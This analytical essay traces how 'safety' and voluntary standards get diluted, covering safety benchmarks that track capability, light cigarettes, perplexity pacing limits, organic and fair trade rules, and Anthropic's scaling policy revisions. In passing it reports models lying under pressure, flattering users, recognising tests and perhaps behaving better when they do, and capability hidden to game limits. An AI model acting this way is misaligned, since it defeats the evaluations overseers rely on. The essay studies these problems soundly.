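The meaning of "safety" has also widened for reasons that may have nothing to do with marketing. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 observation that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, for instance, researchers used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later came to include milder acts, such as unintentional or single ones, which Haslam called vertical creep. It also spread to new settings and behaviour, such as offices, online abuse and shunning, which he called horizontal creep.

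To show that "safety" has done the same, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind the engineering standards for cars and industrial machinery. There, a system is safe if it does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has crept outwards from this definition to include systemic injustice and threats to human existence, and downwards to include milder effects on mental wellbeing.

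Fearnley and Habli treat both catastrophe and bias as recent additions to the meaning of "safety", which conflicts with the view that AI safety was originally about catastrophe and was later diluted by bias. Someone who started from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would reach a different conclusion about which concerns were added, so the word's broader meaning doesn't by itself show that anyone has watered it down. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. They attribute it mainly to the technology, because AI systems can tailor their output to one person's weaknesses and reach millions of people at once, which older machines could not.

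The main reply to complaints about dilution is that the new harms are real. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers who think that reducing physical harm is necessary but not enough, particularly because AI can reproduce systemic harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the best concept of AI safety to have is one that covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and judges each on its merits.

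Much of this reply is persuasive, and some of the disputed harms don't need a broader definition. Safety engineers already counted death and severe psychological injury, so a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user to commit suicide is unsafe by that older definition. But the reply does not justify the averaged score. A broad definition can reasonably include both rudeness and weapons, but a reduction in one does not make up for an increase in the other. A company can avoid this problem, and leave little room for the meaning of "safe" to shift, by naming the harm in its claim, as in "The model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with nerve agents, up from 94."

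### Testing the safety tests

A test may not measure what its precise name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the meaning of the forum term to presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. It examined whether popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measured anything that would not have improved anyway as models grew.

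The researchers first needed one number for each model's general ability. They recorded the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest.

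Next, they compared each safety benchmark with the capability score using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Suppose five models rank first to fifth in capability, and the same models come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety test. The two orders nearly agree, and the correlation is 80%. It can range from minus 100%, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.

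Developers treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench, which has a language model grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1%. Each test's correlation with the amount of computing used in training was almost the same as its correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues noted that ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and they called anything below 40% low. By that standard, MT-Bench looks like another capability test. Chatbot Arena falls slightly below the average, so the evidence against it is a little weaker than Ren and colleagues suggest when they describe both correlations as high "even by the standards of capabilities metrics".

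The companion post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work, and report better results on many safety tests. Some other properties got worse as capability rose. More capable models were more likely to flatter users by agreeing with them, and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

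When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a good result is poor evidence of special effort on safety. The benchmark may still be useful and the property important, since a model that understands instructions better may well cause fewer accidents. The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the improvement, because the developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. As Ren and colleagues acknowledged, a low correlation isn't a mark of quality. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation close to zero.

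The figures are also dated. They come from open models from around 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations could be quite different among today's systems. The method has held up better. In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie only if the model contradicts its own belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on older tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. The older tests had therefore mostly rewarded knowledge, and a company could have advertised that as honesty while quoting the results accurately.

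### Light cigarettes

For about forty years, the tobacco industry promoted a machine measurement to the public as a measure of safety. In 1967 the FTC began testing cigarettes on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A filter trapped the tar, and the commission published the result for each brand. The FTC said at the time that the test compared cigarettes under fixed conditions and did not determine how much tar any person inhaled.

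Manufacturers lowered their results partly by putting rings of tiny holes in the filter. When the machine drew on the cigarette, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke. If half of each puff was air, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contained only 17.5 millilitres of smoke. But people smoke for nicotine, and when they get less they tend to make up the difference, which researchers call compensatory smoking. Someone who took a 70-millilitre puff from the same cigarette would get 35 millilitres of smoke, as much as the machine drew from a cigarette without holes. Smokers also took more puffs, and many covered some of the holes with their lips or fingers without knowing the holes were there.

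The industry knew about this by 1975, when a Philip Morris researcher reported that smokers in a company study took larger puffs from Marlboro Lights and so inhaled no less smoke than from regular Marlboros. The average machine-measured tar of American cigarettes nevertheless fell from nearly 40 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s, and brands with low readings took over most of the market. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and found no convincing sign that the design changes had substantially reduced disease.

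The tar figures were correct machine readings, but the companies used words such as "light" and "mild" to turn them into a false message. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in the American government's racketeering case that the companies had marketed these cigarettes as less harmful while knowing they were not, partly to keep worried smokers from quitting. She ordered them to drop the descriptors. In 2009 Congress banned "light", "mild" and "low", starting in June 2010, unless a manufacturer first got permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

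Marlboro Lights then became Marlboro Gold, in much the same packet. The researchers Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert later reported that 92% of smokers found it easy to identify their usual brand a year after the ban, by which time the colours had come to mean what the words had meant.

Kessler had internal documents showing what the companies knew, and nobody has produced comparable evidence about AI companies and their benchmarks. But AI tests have the same technical weakness, because a product can behave differently when tested than in use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation at rates well above chance. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results would be accurate but of little use for predicting how it will behave with customers.

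### Perplexity as a speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, which raised the problem of how to measure their speed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

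Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well.

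*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own losses back to GPT-3.5, measured on its internal source code. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, so publishing the losses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, though the proposed limit had not yet done so.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version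 of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic computed the scores itself, so outsiders can't verify the exact numbers, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for a small error to explain.

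Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as capable. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarised Kaplan's view that this would cost almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would pass any limit. The measure would understate the model's capability, much as machine tests understate the strength of cigarettes with holes in their filters.

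Anyone who checked would notice the missing Z. Subtler changes are harder to judge, Larsen and colleagues point out, because a company might have an honest reason to divide text into tokens differently or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

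The third drawback is that companies could respond to a limit on pretraining alone by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's warning is more credible because it concerns a fault in Anthropic's own methods.

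Faisal summarized Kaplan's answer as saying the brake would not work, which overstates what Kaplan wrote. Kaplan was eager to collaborate on shared measures. In addition to loss, he wanted to measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also conceded that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

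Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, agreed with most of the criticism but still supported a limit. They thought people would probably notice flagrant gaming and could then improve the standard. They were more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and leap ahead once it ended. Their support also depended on having a reasonable third party judge whether companies were complying. Kaplan proposed placing outside auditors inside the laboratories, while Pachocki's post did not specify who would judge compliance.

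## How organic and fair trade standards were weakened

Organic farming and fair trade have long had written standards and outsiders who decide whether a company has met them, which Kaplan and Pachocki were still discussing for AI. Both grew from small movements into large markets, and both changed their rules as big companies came in.

The sociologists Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard argued in 2010 that standards are the weak point of movements like these. A company that wants to neutralise a trade union has to deal with its leaders and members, but when a movement works through a label, its demands are in a document, and a company that wants the label without the expense can press to change that document. Jaffee's *Weak Coffee* (2012) argued that such movements are co-opted mainly through standard dilution, the weakening of what a label or rule requires while its name stays the same.

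This argument holds only if the standards became weaker and the companies caused it. Comparing old and new texts can settle whether the standards became weaker, but not whether the companies were the reason.

### Organic farming gets a legal definition

In the 1980s, dozens of private groups and state agencies certified American organic food, each under its own rules. Congress replaced these rules with a national standard in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990. The Act barred synthetic substances from food sold as organic, except those on a National List, and created a National Organic Standards Board to propose the exceptions, as a federal appeals court explained in *Harvey v. Veneman* (1st Cir. 2005).

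The board has 15 seats: four for farmers, three for environmentalists, three for consumer or public-interest advocates, and five for processors, a retailer, a certifier and a scientist. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) can reject a synthetic substance the board proposes, but it can't add one without a proposal from the board.

USDA took seven years to produce a first draft of the detailed rules. The draft, published in December 1997, did not rule out irradiation, sewage sludge as fertiliser or genetically engineered crops. Most organic farmers thought all three contradicted the meaning of "organic". The public sent in 275,603 comments, most of them hostile. USDA published a new draft in March 2000 and a final rule that December. The final rule banned all three, with an exception for some genetically engineered animal vaccines, and came fully into force in October 2002.

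The exclusion of sewage sludge from organic farming is the clearest case of public comment preventing dilution of the standards, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could understand what was wrong with sludge, and no established organic company depended on it, so farmers, shoppers and the organic industry all opposed it. A technical-sounding change that helped the industry would have met much less resistance.

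### The rule that turned a standard into a ceiling

Farms hire a certifier rather than dealing directly with USDA inspectors. The certifier may be a private firm, a non-profit or a state agency, and many certifiers have their own seals, which appear beside the government's. Under the final rule, a certifier could not require farms to exceed the federal minimum in order to use its seal.

There were good reasons for this. One of the Act's stated purposes was to assure consumers that organic products "meet a consistent standard", and few shoppers could have kept track of dozens of seals with different meanings. Strict certifiers had also sometimes refused ingredients that other certifiers had approved, which made it hard to manufacture anything with more than a few ingredients. The First Circuit upheld the rule.

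But the ceiling also removed a source of pressure to raise the standard. Previously, a certifier could compete by being stricter, and if shoppers came to prefer its seal, other certifiers had a reason to follow. Under the ceiling, a farmer could still exceed the federal rules but could not earn a stricter certifier's seal for it. Anyone who wanted a higher standard had to persuade the federal government, though the Act lets states, unlike private certifiers, set stricter rules if USDA approves. Proposals for a federal AI law that would override state laws now raise a similar question about whether states can set stricter rules.

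Organic rules required that hens have access to the outdoors, and in 2002 a certifier refused to approve a Massachusetts egg farm because its hens would have only a roofed porch. USDA overruled the certifier. Without changing the text of the rule, this interpretation let large egg producers keep tens of thousands of hens in a building with a porch and sell the eggs under the same seal as a farm with pasture. USDA issued a rule against the practice in January 2017, withdrew it under the next administration in 2018, and issued a similar one in 2023 that gave existing egg farms until 2029 to meet parts of it.

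### A blueberry grower goes to court

Arthur Harvey, an organic inspector who grew organic blueberries in Maine, sued USDA in 2002, arguing that nine provisions of its rule were looser than the Act allowed. The most important concerned processed food. Under the Act, processors could not "add any synthetic ingredient", yet the rule listed 38 synthetic substances they could use. USDA replied that the National List allowed exceptions. In January 2005 the First Circuit ruled for Harvey on that point, finding that the Act's section on the list allowed synthetic substances in growing food but not in processing it.

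He also won his challenge to USDA's rule on converting dairy herds to organic production. The Act required a herd to be managed organically for 12 months before its milk could be sold as organic, but USDA let farmers who were converting a whole herd use feed that was only 80% organic for the first nine months. The court held that USDA had no power to create this exception.

Viña (2005), in *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program*, counted a third win for Harvey. One passage of the rule could have let processors use any non-organic farm ingredient when a certifier decided that no organic version was available. USDA told the court that the passage covered only five listed products, such as cornstarch and pectin, although the agency had apparently read it more broadly in 2000. The court made the narrow reading binding.

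The ruling on synthetics alarmed the industry. Supermarket News pointed out that the disputed substances included baking powder and ethylene, which controls the ripening of pineapples, and warned that the decision threatened the labels on most processed organic food. That part of the market mattered most to large companies, which had been buying organic brands for several years. General Mills had bought the owner of Cascadian Farm in 1999, and Dean Foods had taken full control of Horizon Organic, a leading milk brand, in 2004. *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (Fiser, 2007) reported that organic sales had grown by 15% to 21% a year since 1997 and reached $13.8 billion in 2005, or 2.5% of all American food sales.

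Within ten months, in November 2005, Congress used an agricultural spending law to amend the Act so that the ban covered only synthetic ingredients "not appearing on the National List". It also deleted the clause the court had relied on. Congress left no committee report or other legislative history explaining the change. Harvey went back to court and argued that the new wording covered ingredients but not processing aids, which largely disappear before the food reaches a shop. In *Harvey v. Johanns* (2007), the First Circuit called this argument "too clever by half" and accepted that Congress had meant to restore the old rule. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, filed a brief supporting the government.

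Whether this was dilution depends on the starting point. The standard became weaker than the one in the 1990 Act, without the public comment that had saved it in 1998. But the products in shops did not change, because processors had been using the 38 substances since the rule took effect. A ban on baking powder would also have done little for shoppers who mainly wanted to avoid pesticides. Critics can fairly say that the industry protected an existing loophole, but the episode is weaker evidence of a decline in organic food than they often suggest.

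Harvey's other wins lasted longer. Companies that wanted to use additional non-organic farm ingredients had to apply for each one. Congress gave dairy farmers a narrower exception than the one the court had struck down. During the 12-month conversion to organic production, they could feed their cows crops from their own land if that land was in its third year of organic management.

### When established companies want stricter rules

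In the years that followed, parts of the industry asked USDA to be stricter. The Organic Trade Association (2019) complained that some certifiers let dairies routinely bring in non-organic animals and convert them for a year, instead of requiring them to raise their own replacements organically from before birth. Organic feed is expensive, and a dairy that bought two-year-old conventional heifers avoided buying two years of it for each animal. Dairies that followed the stricter reading of the rule were losing money to those that did not. In 2015, USDA proposed to stop the practice, but it did not do so until 2022.

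USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) dealt with fraud. Harvey had objected in 2002 that the rule exempted wholesalers and distributors who handled only packaged goods. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that food in a sealed container can't be contaminated. But conventional grain can be relabeled as organic, and several large frauds in the 2010s involved grain. The 2023 rule narrowed the exemptions, so many brokers and traders now need certification, and it required an electronic certificate for every organic import. USDA's *National Organic Program; Market Development for Mushrooms and Pet Food* (2024) set specific standards for two products that the original rule had not properly covered, with compliance due by February 2027.

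These changes suggest that companies resist rules that would raise their own costs and support rules that catch competitors who cheat, so their involvement does not steadily weaken a standard. The large processors and the Organic Trade Association wanted the looser rule on synthetic ingredients, but members who had already paid to comply wanted the stricter rule on dairy replacements and imports. Jaffee and Howard's argument therefore applies best to requirements that established companies do not already meet.

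### Fair trade without a law

American law does not define fair trade. The label began in the Netherlands in 1988 as Max Havelaar. In 1997, the national schemes that copied it formed the international body now called Fairtrade International. Its coffee standard guaranteed growers a minimum price and a premium to spend on shared projects. Growers had to be smallholders in democratic cooperatives. Buyers had to offer them up to 60% of the payment before the harvest, so that they did not have to borrow from moneylenders.

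Paul Rice, who had spent eleven years working with farmers in Nicaragua, founded the American affiliate, TransFair USA (later Fair Trade USA), in 1998. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, American sales of certified coffee grew from 76,059 pounds that year to almost 110 million pounds in 2009. Even then, certified coffee was only about 4% of the speciality coffee market.

Most of that growth depended on large companies. In 2000, Starbucks agreed to sell fair trade coffee after activists threatened it with protests. Until then, American companies had to buy at least 5% of their coffee on fair trade terms to use the label. Starbucks started with less than 1%, and TransFair dropped the threshold (Jaffee and Howard, 2016, *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*). Small roasters that sold only fair trade coffee complained that Starbucks was getting a free ride on their reputation.

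By 2009 Starbucks was buying more than 10% of its coffee on fair trade terms, twice the old 5% threshold. That threshold might have kept Starbucks out, in which case dropping it helped cooperatives a great deal. But nothing required Starbucks to buy more, and any other company could stay below 1% indefinitely. The stricter approach might have been to admit companies at a low level and require them to increase their purchases each year, as one breakaway label later did.

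Nestlé, then the target of long-running boycotts, got the fair trade seal for one British coffee in 2005. Doherty and Davies (2012), in *Where now for fair trade*, describe the licences that Nestlé, Walmart and Tesco received that year as the start of a dramatic rise in corporate involvement. Sales of certified goods in Britain rose from less than £100 million in 2003 to £1.32 billion in 2011. Over the same period, the standard was loosened in several places. In December 2008, the international body suspended its requirements for traceability and advance payment for several products. The movement's pioneers had already paid to build supply chains around these rules, so the newcomers gained a cost advantage over them.

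### A price that stood still

A standard can also weaken if it isn't updated. The fair trade minimum price for coffee was $1.26 a pound in 1988, with no adjustment for inflation. Jaffee and Howard cite an estimate that it had lost 41% of its real value even after small increases in 2007 and 2008. The international body raised it to $1.40 in 2011, but Jaffee and Howard calculated that by 2014 it would have needed to be $2.70 to match its 1988 value to growers. It stayed at $1.40 until 2023, when it rose to $1.80.

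Doherty and Davies argue that the fair trade minimum price was flawed from the start, long before Nestlé or Starbucks took part, so they don't blame the large buyers, despite those buyers' obvious interest in a low price. They add that the minimum was still well above the market price in bad years. Their point about timing is persuasive about the original design, but it doesn't explain why the minimum stayed at $1.40 for another twelve years, although cooperatives had their own reasons to fear that a higher price would drive buyers to cheaper labels.

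The Stanford Social Innovation Review described another problem with the guarantee. Suppose a farmer has two bags of coffee, one worth $1.70 a pound on the open market and the other $1.20, and has a fair trade buyer for only one of them at $1.40. Selling the better bag as fair trade brings in $2.60 for a pound of each ($1.40 plus $1.20), while selling the worse one that way brings in $3.10 ($1.40 plus $1.70). The farmer therefore sends the fair trade buyer the worse coffee, and buyers come to see no reason to pay more than the minimum. Dennis Macray, formerly of Starbucks, told the magazine that for some cooperatives the fair trade price had become "the ceiling, not the floor". This ceiling resulted from how the market worked, unlike the legal one that organic certifiers ran into.

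### Why Fair Trade USA left

In September 2011, Fair Trade USA announced that it would leave the international fair trade system at the end of the year. It wanted to certify coffee from plantations and from smallholders outside cooperatives. The international body already allowed plantations for tea, bananas and flowers, but reserved coffee, cocoa and several other crops for small farmers. The reserved crops brought in 76% of fair trade revenue.

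The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee* reported Rice's argument that fair trade was "on really moral thin ice" if it excluded the poorest, meaning labourers who cannot join a farmers' cooperative because they own no land. This was a serious point, because small farms in Costa Rica, including fair trade ones, hired migrant pickers from Nicaragua and Panama, and Rice admitted that fair trade's benefits did not reach them. The president of the United Farm Workers, the American farm labourers' union, signed Rice's petition.

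Rice also gave a more commercial reason. Large roasters wanted to mix plantation and cooperative beans and label the blend fair trade, and he thought campaigners were arrogant to ask them to change their recipes. Fair Trade USA earned $6.7 million in certification fees in 2010. Like TRUSTe with its privacy seals, it made more money when more companies qualified.

Cooperatives feared that plantations would undercut them. In 2011 they could already sell only 31% of their harvests on fair trade terms, because there were not enough buyers, and the rest went to the ordinary market. Every sack that a plantation sold under the label might replace one of theirs. Equal Exchange, the oldest American fair trade coffee company, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Fair Trade USA's biggest customer, Green Mountain Coffee, to withdraw its support, but Green Mountain stayed with Fair Trade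 USA.

American shoppers soon had four fair trade labels to choose from. Jaffee and Howard compared their standards at around 2015.

| Label | Plantation coffee | Minimum share of a company's purchases | Certified content for a seal on mixed products | Small farmers' role in running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | Allowed | None | 20% | No seats |
| Fairtrade America (the international body's replacement) | Not allowed | None | 20% | Half the assembly and 4 of 11 board seats |
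| Fair for Life | Allowed | Yes | 80% | No seats |
| Small Producers' Symbol | Not allowed | 5%, rising to 25% | 50% | They own it |

The established fair trade label loosened its rules while it had a monopoly, and its newer challengers were stricter in many respects. Researchers who study labels usually expect newer rivals to be weaker, because industries tend to respond to a strict label by creating an easier one. But Jaffee and Howard found that the stricter a fair trade label was, the smaller it tended to be. The Small Producers' Symbol, probably the closest to the movement's original principles, had nine licensed companies, while Fair Trade USA had kept most of the large companies.

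Some large companies have since left fair trade labels. Cadbury moved its British chocolate to its owner's in-house programme in 2016, and in 2020 Nestlé moved KitKat to the Rainforest Alliance, a certifier that sets no minimum price for cocoa. Because companies can leave, there is a limit to how far any voluntary label can tighten its rules, even one that small farmers control.

### Did farmers and the land lose?

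The best reply to Jaffee and Howard is that a weaker standard applied widely may do more good than a strict one applied narrowly. Suppose a strict label earns farmers an extra 30 cents a pound on a million pounds of coffee, or $300,000. A looser label that earns them an extra 5 cents a pound on 100 million pounds brings in $5 million. The figures are invented, and the looser label might take customers from the stricter one, but on these numbers farmers as a whole would be far better off even if it took all of them.

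Certified land and sales have grown. The Swiss research institute FiBL counted about 11 million hectares of organic land worldwide in 1999 and nearly 99 million in 2023, though more than half of the 2023 total was in Australia, where much of it was grazing land. American organic farmland grew from 1.8 million acres in 2000 to 4.9 million in 2021, which was still less than 1% of the country's farmland.

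Wildlife on organic farms is a better test of whether standards were diluted than the industry's growth. In 2014 Sean Tuck and colleagues combined 94 studies comparing organic with conventional farms and found about 30% more species on the organic ones. The difference showed no sign of shrinking over the thirty years the studies covered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that organic farming had lost its substance. However, most of the farms were in Europe, where the rules differ from USDA's, and the studies did not cover additives in processed food. Organic fields also yield roughly a fifth less, so producing the same amount of food takes more land.

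Fair trade has had mixed results for coffee farmers. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn (2022) followed Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and found that certified mills got higher prices, particularly when the world price was below the fair trade minimum. Farm owners' incomes rose, but unskilled hired workers did not benefit. In Central America, Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet (2015) found that whenever fair trade paid well, more cooperatives got certified, each sold a smaller share of its crop on fair trade terms, and the cost of certification used up most of the gain.

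Neither coffee study blames large companies for the disappointing results. Hired workers missed out under the stricter, cooperative-only standard, as Rice had said, and de Janvry and colleagues say too many farmers joined for the number of buyers, a problem that more corporate purchasing would ease. The evidence therefore supports Jaffee and Howard's claim that some standards became weaker, partly because of large buyers, but it does not show that farmers ended up worse off than they would have been under a purer, smaller label.

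Some in the fair trade movement wanted to change how trade works and who controls it. Paying for plantation workers' dental care changes neither. By that measure, fair trade has been co-opted more thoroughly than farmers' incomes suggest.

### What slowed the weakening

Public comment and lawsuits both succeeded against USDA but failed against Congress. An agency has to publish its proposals, answer objections and stay within the law, but Congress can change the law, as it did in 2005 with a few words in a long spending bill. Courts also defer to an agency where a statute is vague, so Harvey's best arguments relied on precise wording. He won on a flat ban and a 12-month rule, and lost on provisions that left room for judgment. A movement that wants its standard to hold up in court should therefore write numbers and prohibitions into it.

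Reserved seats helped too, but voting rules matter as much as the number of seats. Each synthetic substance on the National List comes up for review every five years. Until 2013, it stayed on the list only if two-thirds of the organic board voted to renew it, so six of the 15 members could remove it. That year USDA reversed the procedure, and a substance now stays unless two-thirds vote to remove it, so six members can keep it. This moved the burden of proof from those who wanted to use a substance to those who objected to it, without changing the board's membership or the list.

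Small farmers had no votes in the international fair trade body when it began. After more than a decade of pressure, they had half the assembly, and its coffee certification remained closed to plantations. But their votes could not stop Fair Trade USA from leaving, because no American law prevented it from still using the words "fair trade". Federal law stops organic certifiers from setting stricter standards, but it also keeps them from leaving the federal system to set looser ones, because they would lose the right to call anything organic.

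In 2017 the National Organic Standards Board voted 8 to 7 against banning hydroponics, in which plants grow in water or containers instead of the ground. The following year, farmers who thought healthy soil was the whole point of organic farming founded the Real Organic Project. Farms must hold USDA certification to use its label, so they can legally call their food organic, and they must also meet extra rules that exclude hydroponic crops and confined livestock. USDA's accredited certifiers cannot add such requirements, but the project can because it is not one of them. It has signed up more than a thousand farms, a small fraction of the American total, and shoppers who see its label beside the government's still have to find out how the two differ.

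## How AI companies have rewritten their safety commitments

AI companies write their own frontier safety frameworks and can change them without asking anyone outside the company. These frameworks have no equivalent of the National Organic Standards Board. Several governments now require large developers to publish a framework, but leave most of its contents to the developers. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online, so anyone can compare them.

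### How to compare two versions of a promise

Suppose a company promises, "If a model fails our weapons test, we will not release it until an outside auditor approves its safeguards." The promise has five parts: what triggers it (a failed test), what the company must then do (hold the model back), who decides whether the trigger has occurred (the company), who checks the safeguards (the auditor), and what ends the obligation (only the auditor's approval).

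The company could weaken any of these parts by changing a few words, and still have a weapons policy with the same title. It could replace "fails our weapons test" with "poses a serious weapons risk", which leaves more room for judgment. It could also change "will not release" to "will consider delaying", replace the auditor with its own safety team, or add "unless a rival has released a similar model".

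Standard dilution changes what a company could do without breaking its safety commitments. Comparing versions of those commitments shows this change, but not whether the company follows them.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework. Eleven companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

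Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready or stop. In the opening lines of version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

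That sentence is missing from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (roughly, one that dramatically speeds up AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, while its own safeguards are worse. Anthropic moved the stronger safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs into a list of recommendations, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

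The table compares the first version, the rewrite and version 3.4 using the five questions. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | A model reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to copy itself and survive without help | A model can help make chemical or biological weapons, carry out serious sabotage, or fit two years of AI progress into one | As in 3.0, but Anthropic also looks at its pace across models, and an expected doubling is enough |
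| **What Anthropic must do** | Pause training and release until the safeguards for that level are ready | Keep its existing protections, publish reports and pursue its own goals; delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals | As in 3.0, but Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
| **Who decides** | Anthropic's management, under its board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on rivals being risky too | As in 3.0 |
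| **Who checks** | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic, plus an outside reviewer if it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model | As in 3.0, but the Trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewer |
| **What releases it** | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe | Losing its lead, or lacking strong evidence that rivals are careful | As in 3.0 |

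Anthropic's old promise to pause was never unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic widened the emergency exception in version 2. The company could now lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged this and pressed the American government to act. They add that many people still thought the pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

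The rewrite therefore changed the starting point more than the logic. Before, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. USDA made the same kind of switch in 2013, when it reversed the default for renewing synthetic substances on the organic list.

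Anthropic also removed its unilateral promise of security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, and its descriptions of safeguards for models two levels ahead. The company cut references to nuclear and radiological weapons, and to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability to watch. Weeks later, in April, it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although its policy did not require it to.

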